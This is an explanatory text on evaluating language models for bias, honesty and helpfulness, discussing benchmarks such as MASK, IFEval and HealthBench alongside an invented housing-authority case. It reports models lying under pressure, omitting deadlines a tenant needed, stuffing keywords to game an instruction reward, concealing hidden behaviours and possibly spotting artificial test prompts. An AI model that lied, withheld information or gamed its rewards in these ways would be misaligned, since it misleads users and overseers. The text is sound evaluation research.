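Many evaluators test language models for bias with very short prompts. One such test gives the model the words "nurse is" and compares the probabilities of a male next word (such as "he") and a female one (such as "she"). *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examines whether results like these carry over to longer texts that people might request: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given job, descriptions of imaginary users for product designers, and reading exercises for people learning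 English.

The team used 20 occupations in which most workers are men and 20 in which most are women. For each one, let $p_m$ and $p_f$ be the probabilities of male and female text. They computed three measures and averaged each over the occupations:

- *Neutrality*, $|p_m - p_f|$, is the distance from an even split.
- *Skew*, $p_m - p_f$, is positive if the model favours men overall.
- *Stereotype* is the probability of the gender that is more common in the job minus the probability of the other one.

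A higher neutrality score means more bias, despite the name. The same model can get the worst possible score on one measure and the best on another. A model that writes only about men scores 1 on neutrality and skew, the worst possible result, but 0 on stereotype, because it departs from the stereotype as often as it follows it. A model that always gives each job its stereotypical gender, making every accountant a man and every nurse a woman, scores 1 on neutrality and stereotype but 0 on skew. Each measure is easy to compute from the output, but each is based on a different idea of what counts as bias.

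Across nine language models, the short test had no significant correlation with the corresponding measures on the longer tasks. The model that was least biased on the short test was also the least biased on a longer task no more often than chance. In an earlier version of the study by Lum and colleagues, from 2024, the middle of three sizes of Llama 2 was the least biased on all three short tests. On the longer tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, when random choice would have produced about three.

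With only nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. The models are also old, and the study covers one kind of bias and two genders. It is still a good reason not to choose a product by its score on a short test, because anyone who claims that the test predicts something needs to show that it does.

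Realistic tests have limits too, since results on one of the longer tasks did not predict results on the others. For example, a model's results on bedtime stories were little guide to its results on reading exercises. Lum and colleagues therefore warn an English teacher against using their exercises to choose a model, and recommend testing her intended use. They also did not measure effects on readers, such as whether children draw conclusions about careers from these stories. Whether an even split is the right target for every job is a separate question.

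Some newer evidence suggests that recognising a stereotype and avoiding it are different skills. Giskard's *StereoTales* (2026) reports that all 23 language models it tested produced harmful stereotypes in open-ended stories, including some that the same models identified as harmful when asked. Giskard sells AI testing, so the result would benefit from independent confirmation.

### Political bias split into five parts

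Political bias is a kind of unfairness for which two large developers have published different methods. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) breaks it down into five *axes*:

1. dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms
2. amplifying the user's political stance
3. presenting political opinions as the model's own
4. covering one side where several legitimate views exist
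5. declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply on each axis of bias and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models. Bias was greater on charged questions, especially liberal ones, and usually took the form of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or amplification. Refusals and dismissals were rare.

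Scoring each axis separately makes the result much more useful to a developer, because a model that voices opinions needs different training from one that covers only one side. It also shows how directly each part can be observed. A judge can usually spot a refusal in the reply, but to score one-sided coverage, the judge must first decide which views are legitimate, and that is often what the political argument is about.

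The final score is harder to interpret. In the simplified instructions it published, OpenAI tells the grader to reflect all five axes but gives no weights, so the weighting depends on the grader. Even OpenAI's own reference replies, written to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero, so they are a better baseline than zero. The grader was also one of the models being evaluated, and OpenAI gives no figure for how well its scores agree with people's.

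OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all replies, including recipes and computer code, and OpenAI acknowledges that it partly reflects how seldom people ask politically slanted questions. A claim about political conversations needs the rate among those conversations, which could be up to 1% if they made up 1% of all conversations and contained all the biased replies.

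None of the five axes measures how users perceive a model. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral increased users' trust. Users have politics of their own, so their perceptions don't prove that a model is slanted. But a developer who claims that people can trust a model to be objective needs evidence from both the axes and users' perceptions.

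### Political bias in pairs of replies

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) compares two replies instead of grading one. Each pair of prompts makes the same request from opposing sides, so one might ask for an essay in favour of rent control and the other for an essay against it. A grader judges whether the model engaged with both requests equally well. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs and scored refusals and the acknowledgement of opposing views separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also the grader, was even-handed in 94% of pairs, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

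When grading a pair of essays on rent control, for example, the grader only has to judge whether one is noticeably better than the other, not how good such an essay ought to be. Graders can still disagree about what even-handedness requires. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts. The graders differed most on Llama 4, where GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed although one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

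The two methods miss different problems. Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the replies are any good, because two equally misleading essays would count as even-handed. It also treats any difference between the replies as a fault, even when the evidence favours one side. In Truong and colleagues' terms, it leaves out the morally decisive factors. A question without a political side has no opposing version to pair it with, so the comparison can't detect a slant in the answer.

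OpenAI's set includes neutral questions, but its liberal and conservative questions on a topic differ in more than political slant. One charged liberal question about the American border concerns children dying while seeking asylum, and its conservative counterpart is a call for military action against an invasion. If a model does worse on one of them, the cause may be political bias in the model or the difference between the questions. Neither method scores factual accuracy separately, and both focus on American politics.

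### The authority's report

Paired questions suit the authority's chatbot because two tenants with the same legal problem should get equally good advice. The evaluator takes 400 real questions and asks tenants from group B to rewrite each one in their own words without changing the facts. She sends the chatbot both versions. Housing advisers then mark each reply as legally correct or not, without seeing which version prompted it. In the invented results below, the chatbot answered only the original version correctly for 28 questions and only the rewritten version correctly for 12.

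| Indicator | Group A, or original wording | Group B, or rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: tenants flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Classifier: flagged tenants who lost their homes, by court records | 80% | 80% |
| Classifier: tenants missed, by court records | 20% | 20% |
| Classifier: tenants missed, with informal departures included | 24% | 47% |
| Chatbot: legally correct replies | 88% | 84% |

The difference for the chatbot is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7. The evaluator should publish both rates as well as the difference, since a developer could close the gap by making the advice worse for everyone. She should leave out an overall fairness score because it would average a small gap in legal advice with a large gap in who gets a phone call.

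These results support two specific claims. Judged by court records, the classifier finds the same share of at-risk tenants in both groups, but it misses about half of the at-risk tenants in group B when we also count people who left before a court case. The chatbot's legal advice is slightly less reliable when tenants write the way people in group B usually do. A developer can act on these claims, and a tenants' group can dispute the definitions behind them.

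The authority cannot claim that its AI systems treat tenants fairly. Two of the gaps are evidence against this. Closing them would remove that evidence but would not establish the claim, because the evaluation covered two groups and one kind of rewording, and did not track whether the calls or the advice helped tenants equally.

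## Worked case: honesty

The housing authority would also like to tell tenants that its chatbot is honest. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord has to repair the heating, and the chatbot wrongly says no. A housing adviser can look up the law and see that the answer is false, but she can't tell from the answer whether the model had the law wrong or would have answered correctly without an instruction to discourage repair requests. The first fault calls for better sources, and the second for different instructions or training.

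### Five properties that share a name

Let $T$ be the truth about a question, $B$ what the model believes, and $S$ what it states. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses these three terms to separate honesty from accuracy. They also help distinguish three other properties that people call honesty.

| Property | Question | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Does $S$ match $T$? | The answer and an answer key |
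| Accuracy | Does $B$ match $T$? | An answer key and an estimate of the belief |
| Honesty | Does $S$ match $B$? | An estimate of the belief |
| Calibration | Are answers given with 80% confidence right 80% of the time? | Many answers with stated confidence, and an answer key |
| Candour about omissions | Does the answer include what the model knew and the listener needed? | Evidence of what the model knew, and a rule for what matters |

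Truthfulness and calibration are the only parts of honesty that evaluators can measure without making a claim about what the model believes. If a chatbot says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident. Whether it is also dishonest depends on whether its own estimate was lower than the 90% it stated.

A coding agent's candour is almost directly observable when an evaluator can compare its report with its log, though she still has to decide which omissions matter. When a chatbot answers from memory, the evaluator has no log of the information it had to draw on.

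### How truthfulness tests came to stand for honesty

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Developers have often treated results on such tests as evidence of honesty. Ren and colleagues cite Anthropic, which in 2023 described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". It is understandable to confuse accuracy with honesty, because honest speakers usually say true things and it is much easier to obtain an answer key than to find out what a model believes.

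The trouble is that knowledge raises the score too. Suppose a model always answers yes or no, its beliefs are right with probability $a$, and it states what it believes with probability $h$, whether or not the belief is right. An answer is true if the model states a correct belief or contradicts a false one, so the share of true answers is

$$t = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If two models both state their beliefs 80% of the time, but one has correct beliefs on 60% of the questions and the other on 95%, their truthfulness scores will be 56% and 77%. Anyone who treats these scores as measures of honesty will conclude that the second model is 21 points more honest, although both models contradict their beliefs equally often. The strong correlation between truthfulness and capability in *Safetywashing* is what one would expect if truthfulness scores rise with the accuracy of a model's beliefs.

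The history of TruthfulQA also fits this explanation. Larger models at first scored worse because they repeated misconceptions more often, and still larger ones later scored better. It is simpler to suppose that models learned the misconceptions first and the corrections later. If the test measured honesty, the scores would mean that models became less honest as they grew and then more honest again.

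### How MASK measures lying

MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it to compare what a model says under pressure with what the same model says when nothing is at stake. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public and 500 are private, so that the team can check whether models do better on the ones they may have trained on. Each example goes through five steps:

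1. *Proposition.* This is a factual statement with one part left open, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The example also records the truth (the rate was 11.4%).
2. *Pressure prompt.* A scenario written by a person gives the model a reason to say something false. It might ask for a press statement that the true figure would undermine.
3. *Neutral belief questions.* The evaluator asks the model about the proposition three times without the pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, she also asks two related questions. A model that answers inconsistently counts as having no belief.
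4. *Extraction.* An LLM judge reads each reply and records which answer it commits to, if any. A phrase like "some people say" does not count as a commitment.
5. *Comparison.* A program compares the recorded answers. If the statement and the belief differ, the reply is a lie. If the model committed to nothing under pressure, it was evasive. Comparing the belief with the truth gives the accuracy score.

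The judge therefore never has to decide whether a reply is dishonest. Ren and colleagues first considered having the judge compare the statement and the belief directly, but found this unreliable and hard to interpret. To check the automated process, they labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones on 86.4%. Given the sample size, the true agreement rate could be about five points higher or lower.

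The pressure takes six forms. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the official leaderboard, gives their shares of the private examples.

| Scenario | Share | What tempts the model to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | 27.0% | The instructions disclose a fact and encourage the model to hide it |
| Known facts | 20.6% | The situation gives a reason to deny something well documented |
| Continuations | 20.6% | The user wants more of a draft that contains falsehoods |
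| Disinformation | 12.4% | The user asks for misinformation |
| Doubling down | 11.0% | The model has already said something false |
| Fabricated statistics | 8.4% | The task invites invented or altered numbers |

### What the scores show

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. In their main table, lying rates range from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Contributors had tried their scenarios on seven models and looked for scenarios that led them to lie, so these rates don't estimate how often the models lie in ordinary use.

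The most informative result is that, across 27 models, accuracy scores tended to rise with the computing power used in training (rank correlation +0.87), while honesty scores tended to fall (−0.60). This is good evidence that the two scores measure different properties, although the models came from only five families and so were not independent.

The MASK result is weaker evidence that larger models lie more. In the Alignment Forum post announcing the benchmark, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the team reported that other versions of the honesty score had somewhat weaker negative correlations with model size. They were confident only that honesty did not improve with scale.

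By October 2026, the best score on the MASK leaderboard was 96.3%, where 100% means no lies, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with extended reasoning. At least six models had been added since the September 2025 version (Scale AI, *MASK*, 2025). Four of them scored between 85.4% and 96.3%, and the other two scored 48.4% and 42.4%.

Few scores have been published for models released in 2026. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's project, notes that few frontier models released since the MASK paper have a reported result. The researcher tested seven of these newer models. Most were about as honest as the old trend would predict, or less honest, but two were much more honest and also among the most accurate. The preview gives no figures and doesn't name the two models.

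*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for Meta's Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, two slightly older open models. This gap supports a suggestion by Ren and colleagues that honesty scores depend more on how developers design and fine-tune a model than on its size.

Small differences between models' scores are less reliable. In the paper, Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28.0% of cases, giving it an honesty score of 72.0%, 1.4 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the leaderboard it scored 61.4%, almost 11 points behind. The leaderboard uses only the private examples, but random variation is unlikely to explain a drop that large, so the settings probably differed too.

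An honesty score also depends on what counts as the system and what counts as its statement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.3% on the leaderboard without extended reasoning and 82.1% with it. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* found that scores fell when the judge considered only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. If users will never see that reasoning, the lower score is the relevant one.

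### Evasion and omission

The headline score in *The MASK Benchmark* is $1 - P(\text{lie})$, so a model that evades every question gets 100%. One of the benchmark's creators defended this in a comment on the paper's LessWrong version, arguing that a fully evasive model has told no lies of commission. That is a fair reading of "lie", but a tenant who gets only evasive answers from a chatbot probably wouldn't call it honest.

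Evasion makes a large difference to the results. No model shown in the paper stated its belief in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score of 73.4% must include at least 27 points of evasion or missing beliefs, and more than a third of its committed answers were lies. Scale Labs puts evasion and missing beliefs together at about 25% to 35% for all models. If that range applies to the newer models, one that scores 96% would still state its belief more than 60% of the time, so the newer high scores can't come mainly from evasion.

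Missing beliefs can also distort the comparison between small and large models. Ren and colleagues found that larger models more often gave consistent answers to the neutral questions. Suppose a small model has a stable belief in 60% of the examples, a large one has a stable belief in 90%, and each lies in half the cases where it has one. Their lying rates across all examples will be 30% and 45%, so the large model will look less honest. This may account for some of the negative correlation between honesty and scale. Evaluators can avoid this problem by publishing separate rates for honest answers, false answers, evasive answers and missing beliefs.

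Omissions are harder to fix, because MASK counts them as evasion. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell a tenant that she can claim compensation but not mention that the deadline is Friday. The LessWrong commenter accepted that omissions can manipulate what a user believes, and called measuring them an interesting direction for future work.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built an honesty test that counts omissions. They tell the model in its instructions that it made a particular mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a piece of code, and the affected user then asks about its work. Each scenario specifies what the model must disclose, and a reply that leaves this out counts as dishonest. The method works because the experimenters supplied the knowledge themselves.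 Listing everything relevant that a model learned in training would be much harder.

### Belief and intent

MASK defines a belief as an answer that a model gives consistently when it is not under pressure. This makes belief measurable, but the definition can miss a lie that the model tells everywhere. If a developer trained a chatbot to deny a product's faults in every conversation, the chatbot would also deny them when asked neutrally, and MASK would count the denial as an honest statement of a false belief.

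The definition can also count honest answers as lies, because a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity, though it readily dropped other roles. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. An evaluator who compared its answers with and without the prompt would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude scenarios that offer new evidence for a falsehood, but an assigned identity can also change what a model believes.

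More than a quarter of the scenarios give the facts in the prompt. These scenarios include no neutral questions and rely on the assumption that the model believes those facts.

The labels have some independent support. After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues asked it, outside its role, whether what it had said was true. Its answers agreed with the labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK classed as clearly honest or clearly a lie. This shows that GPT-4o could usually recognise the statements as false, but not that it had meant anyone to believe them.

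Ren and colleagues define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the aim of getting someone to accept it. Their automated process checks only whether the statement differs from the belief. They explain that they wrote the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately.

Testing for intent to deceive would take further experiments. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. An evaluator could similarly vary what a model knows about its listener. If the model tells the same falsehood to someone who it knows has the documents disproving it, the model is probably not trying to change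 that person's mind.

### The role-play objection

Smith and colleagues' most serious objection is that a model may treat the scenario as fiction. An actor who says false things on stage deceives nobody, because the audience knows it is a play. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are still secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its rigid posture and steady voice before assuring him that everything was safe. MASK would label this reply a lie, even though the model may have been writing fiction.

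Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK and asked whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. Larger and newer models generally found most of them unrealistic. All but one model rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a set of real prompts from software developers. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the MASK prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher or engineer.

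The researchers acknowledge that asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may itself make the model suspicious. A model that can recognize an artificial prompt when asked may not have been considering whether it was artificial while replying. The experiment shows that many of the scenarios look artificial to these models, but not how much this affected their answers.

One reply is that MASK measures a propensity, so it does not need to label every case correctly. Smith and colleagues accept that the benchmark was framed as a measure of propensity. A measured lying rate can still rank models correctly if labelling errors affect all the models equally.

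The errors probably don't affect all models equally. Suppose two models each lie in 20% of the scenarios they take seriously and say false things in 60% of those they treat as fiction. If the weaker model treats 30% of scenarios as fiction and the stronger one 80%, their measured lying rates will be 32% and 52%. The stronger model looks much less honest, although both behave identically when they take a scenario seriously. A reader commenting on *AISN 49*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter about the benchmark, similarly suggested that more capable models may simply be better at taking on whatever role the prompt implies.

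When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful, honesty scores rose by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. The instruction may have made the models more honest, or it may have indicated that the user did not want a performance.

The objection is strongest against the claim that a model set out to deceive someone. It matters much less when a company instructs a chatbot to act as its loyal spokesperson and a customer asks it a real question. The customer doesn't know about the role-play, and a false answer can cost her money whatever the model's aim. MASK scores are therefore better evidence of whether a model will say false things when its instructions favour doing so than of whether it has deceptive aims.

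### Whether honesty is one property

If honesty were a single underlying trait, a good score for resisting pressure would also be evidence that a model admits its mistakes and discloses what users need to know. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trait using *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it is being deceptive. They trained each probe on the activity of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, under an honest and a dishonest instruction, then tested the probes on ten sets of replies.

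A standard probe, trained with a general instruction to be deceptive, had an average AUROC of 0.689, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 on MASK's known facts, where it usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered an airline executive's question about software faults in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model stepping out of its role.

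They also trained probes for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. A probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the result on known facts to 0.697. Choosing the best specific probe for each set gave an average of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the single probe that did best on separate validation data.

Some of that gain comes from picking the winner after seeing the results. But when the researchers picked the best probe on half of a set, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, against about 6% by chance. So kinds of deception really do differ, at least in this model. They also overlap a lot. The 16 probes fell into four groups, and Natarajan and colleagues accept that the probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

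Herbster and colleagues provide stronger evidence for something shared. They found one pattern of internal activity that separated honest from dishonest replies in 50 of their scenarios about past mistakes, and strengthened it while a model was writing. This significantly raised scores on MASK and reduced deception in a version of *Among Us*, a game in which hidden "imposters" try to eliminate the other players. It also doubled the rate of discovering hidden behaviours in AuditBench, a set of models trained to conceal them.

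The two studies are compatible. Different kinds of dishonesty could share one cause and also have separate causes, much as a test score can depend on both general ability and knowledge of the subject. Changing the shared cause would then improve honesty on many tests, while a probe trained on one kind of deception would still miss others. In that case, a general honesty score would reflect the shared cause but poorly predict any particular kind of dishonesty.

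Comparing models' scores across several tests would help settle the matter, but success at deception is not always a sign of dishonesty. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 12 models play *Among Us* in a three-dimensional world. As imposters, whose role is to deceive the other players, the models won between 36.5% and 70.8% of their games.

Even if these win rates correlated with MASK scores, it would be hard to say why. The game requires imposters to deceive, so a model that never lies to users could play the part without being any less honest. Winning also takes skill, and models that did well as imposters tended to do well as ordinary players (the correlation was 0.71). This suggests that the win rate largely reflects general ability at the game.

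### Testing the authority's chatbot

The authority can avoid some of these problems by testing its chatbot under the instructions it will use in practice. Suppose one instruction is to keep down the number of repair requests. The evaluator sends the chatbot 300 real questions from tenants about repairs, then asks about the same legal points several times without that instruction. In these invented results, the chatbot's answers match its neutral answers in 246 cases and contradict them in 12. It evades 30 questions and has no stable view on the other 12.

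The chatbot scores 96% by MASK's formula, but advisers who reread the 300 replies find 45 that omit a deadline the tenant needed to know about. When the evaluator asks the chatbot directly about each of those deadlines, it gives the right date in 33 cases, which means it could have told those tenants the deadline. In the other 12 cases it could not reliably give the date, so the authority needs to provide it with better legal information.

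## Worked case: helpfulness

Suppose the authority has corrected the legal information and the chatbot now tells tenants what it knows. It may still not help them much. A tenant asks it to write to her landlord for the return of her \$900 deposit, in no more than 200 words, giving the amount and the date she moved out. The authority could score the letter in four ways:

1. *Checkable instructions.* A program checks the length, the amount and the date.
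2. *An expert rubric.* Housing advisers check whether the letter cites the right rule, sets a deadline for a reply and mentions the photographs she took.
3. *A preference rating.* Tenants read letters from two chatbots and choose the better one.
4. *An outcome.* Two months later, an adviser phones the tenant to ask whether she got her money back.

### Instructions that a program can check

The best-known test of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words, using a keyword at least three times or avoiding commas. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one or more of these instructions, and a short program checks whether the response follows each instruction. Zhou and colleagues left out requests such as "write with a funny tone"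 because there is no clear standard for judging them.

Even automatic checks require some rules of interpretation. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text search will miss it because of the asterisks. IFEval therefore also has a loose score, which tests eight versions of each reply, with and without the asterisks, the first line and the last line, and passes the reply if any version passes. The loose score accepts the bolded sentence, but it also passes some replies that break a word limit, because removing the first line can bring them under it. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

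GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions, a higher rate than for whole prompts, where it had to follow every instruction. The gap can be much wider when prompts contain more instructions. A model that follows each instruction 84% of the time, independently, will follow all three in a prompt only 59% of the time. The tenant needs the whole-prompt rate if a letter with the wrong date is useless to her.

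By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained their models on the 25 types of instruction in IFEval. They built a successor, IFBench, with 58 new types and 300 prompts based on real conversations. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then leading models, scored below 50%. The researchers attributed this to overfitting, which is probably partly right. But they also chose difficult instructions, such as writing two statements for every question, so some of the drop may reflect harder tasks. Both models are now old, so their scores don't show how well current systems perform.

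Their training experiment shows more clearly what such tests leave out. They rewarded Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, for following checkable instructions. They also tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges replies to general requests.

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for instructions only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
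| Rewarded for instructions and general quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

In one extreme case, a user asked how a flower shop should set its prices, and wanted the answer to have certain keywords, at least 972 words and six highlighted sections. The model filled its answer with the keywords, repeated in bold. Adding a reward for general quality recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but erased most of the gain on IFBench.

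A letter to the landlord could likewise meet all three of the tenant's instructions and still cite a law that does not apply to her. But failing to follow an instruction can matter a great deal. If the authority's software requires a fixed data format, a reply in any other format is useless, however good its advice.

### Rubrics written by experts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks experts to say what a good reply contains. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a rival benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A grader, normally GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each one, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available:

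$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j x_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $x_j$ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative points describe things a reply should avoid.

In an invented case, a man reports chest pain. The rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance, 6 for asking when the pain began, 5 for explaining possible causes and 4 for plain language, and subtracts 8 for advising him to wait until morning. A reply that earns all the points except those for the ambulance scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. One that only tells him to call an ambulance scores 40%. The scoring is compensatory, like the weighted averages for the two assistants, so points for less important criteria can outweigh a dangerous omission. *ClinConsensus* instead requires a reply to reach a threshold of coverage.

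The weights also depend on the physicians' judgement. *GAPS* (2025), another rival, argues that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one point above another and has no formal link to medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its own criteria from published guidelines, which makes the source of each criterion easier to check, although a guideline can't determine how much reassurance a worried patient needs.

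HealthBench tested its automated grader against 60,896 physician grades on 34 *consensus criteria*, which many conversations share. It measured agreement by *macro-F1*. The F1 score for a label combines how often the grader is right when it uses that label with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't do well by giving everything the more common label. If two thirds of the criteria were met, a grader that always answered "met" would score only 0.40. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, got 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 replies.

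The grader therefore does much better than chance but is far from perfect. This check covers only consensus criteria, which made up 15% of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied. The other 85% came from conversation-specific rubrics, where agreement could be better or worse.

Physicians are not a fixed standard either. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), differences between physicians and between criteria together explained only 18.2% of the variation in their labels. The remaining 81.8% must partly reflect real differences between replies. It may also include inconsistent grading by individual physicians, but nobody can say how much because no physician graded the same case twice. Removing a few unusually strict physicians would not make the labels much more predictable.

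Average scores on HealthBench hid serious failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that frontier models had doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case performance was about a third lower. It also reports that they were still unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information. A health service that plans to let patients use a chatbot unsupervised needs the worst-case figure at least as much as the average.

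Evaluators now also use HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians with 525 cases. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the benchmark's score as *length-adjusted*, because reply length can influence automated grading. A longer reply has more chances to earn points, and the models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on medical rubrics wrote longer and longer replies.

### What raters reward

Asking people which reply is better avoids having to write criteria, but it is then hard to find out which criteria they use. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of replies from 1 to 5. A different group marked the same replies for ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall rating.

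Refusals lowered helpfulness ratings most. Replies that got facts wrong or misreported what the request contained lowered them much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they occurred in fewer than 1% of replies, so we can't conclude from the study that raters ignore harm. Raters can see a refusal at once, but checking a fact takes effort. They also agreed with each other most about refusals and least about factual errors.

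Marking each error separately did not solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers showed some raters a reply to a different question. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts independently of the question. A bad first impression seems to have affected their other answers, as the halo effect predicts.

Hosking and colleagues then told the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, and carefully checked a sample of the replies themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive replies. The cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers reported more errors in them. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so their own labels are not neutral, but only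 a large bias could reverse both results.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. That figure alone does not show that raters prefer a confident tone, because good replies may warrant one. The experiment with the two tones is better evidence, but it used models from 2023. Its raters were crowdworkers judging news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and a tenant who has to send the letter may read it more carefully than they read those texts.

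An evaluator can try to remove the effect of style from a ranking. In a standard model of paired comparisons, the log-odds that raters prefer a reply from A to one from B are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma(z_A - z_B)$$

where $\theta$ is a chatbot's underlying strength, $z$ is a feature such as length and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature. She can estimate $\gamma$ because lengths vary from pair to pair. Suppose raters prefer A 60% of the time, so that the log-odds are 0.41. If A's replies are 100 words longer and every 100 words add 0.5, then $\theta_A - \theta_B$ is −0.09. With replies of equal length, raters would prefer A only about 48% of the time, and B would rank first.

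Whether the adjusted ranking is fairer depends on why the replies are long. The adjustment is right if A pads its letters, but if they are longer because they list the evidence, the adjustment removes part of what made them helpful. Hosking and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Llama 2, which was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality, so some of its apparent quality may have come from its tone. An evaluator should publish both rankings and have experts check the facts where the rankings differ.

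### What patients achieve with a model

None of these scores measures what someone does after reading a reply. In a randomised study separate from their benchmark review, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them to decide what kind of care each one called for and to name the medical conditions that might explain it. Some participants used one of three language models, and the others formed a control group.

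The models did well when the researchers tested them alone. According to a revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024), people who used them chose the right care no more often than the control group and were worse at naming relevant conditions. Users often gave the models incomplete information and had difficulty using the models' suggestions.

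A rubric could miss whether a chatbot helps a real user. HealthBench gives a model an existing conversation and scores its next reply, whereas a real user decides what to mention and when to stop asking. A chatbot that asks the right follow-up questions may help that user more than one that knows more medicine. Many HealthBench rubrics award points for seeking context, which has some value, but the model earns those points for asking, whatever the patient then decides.

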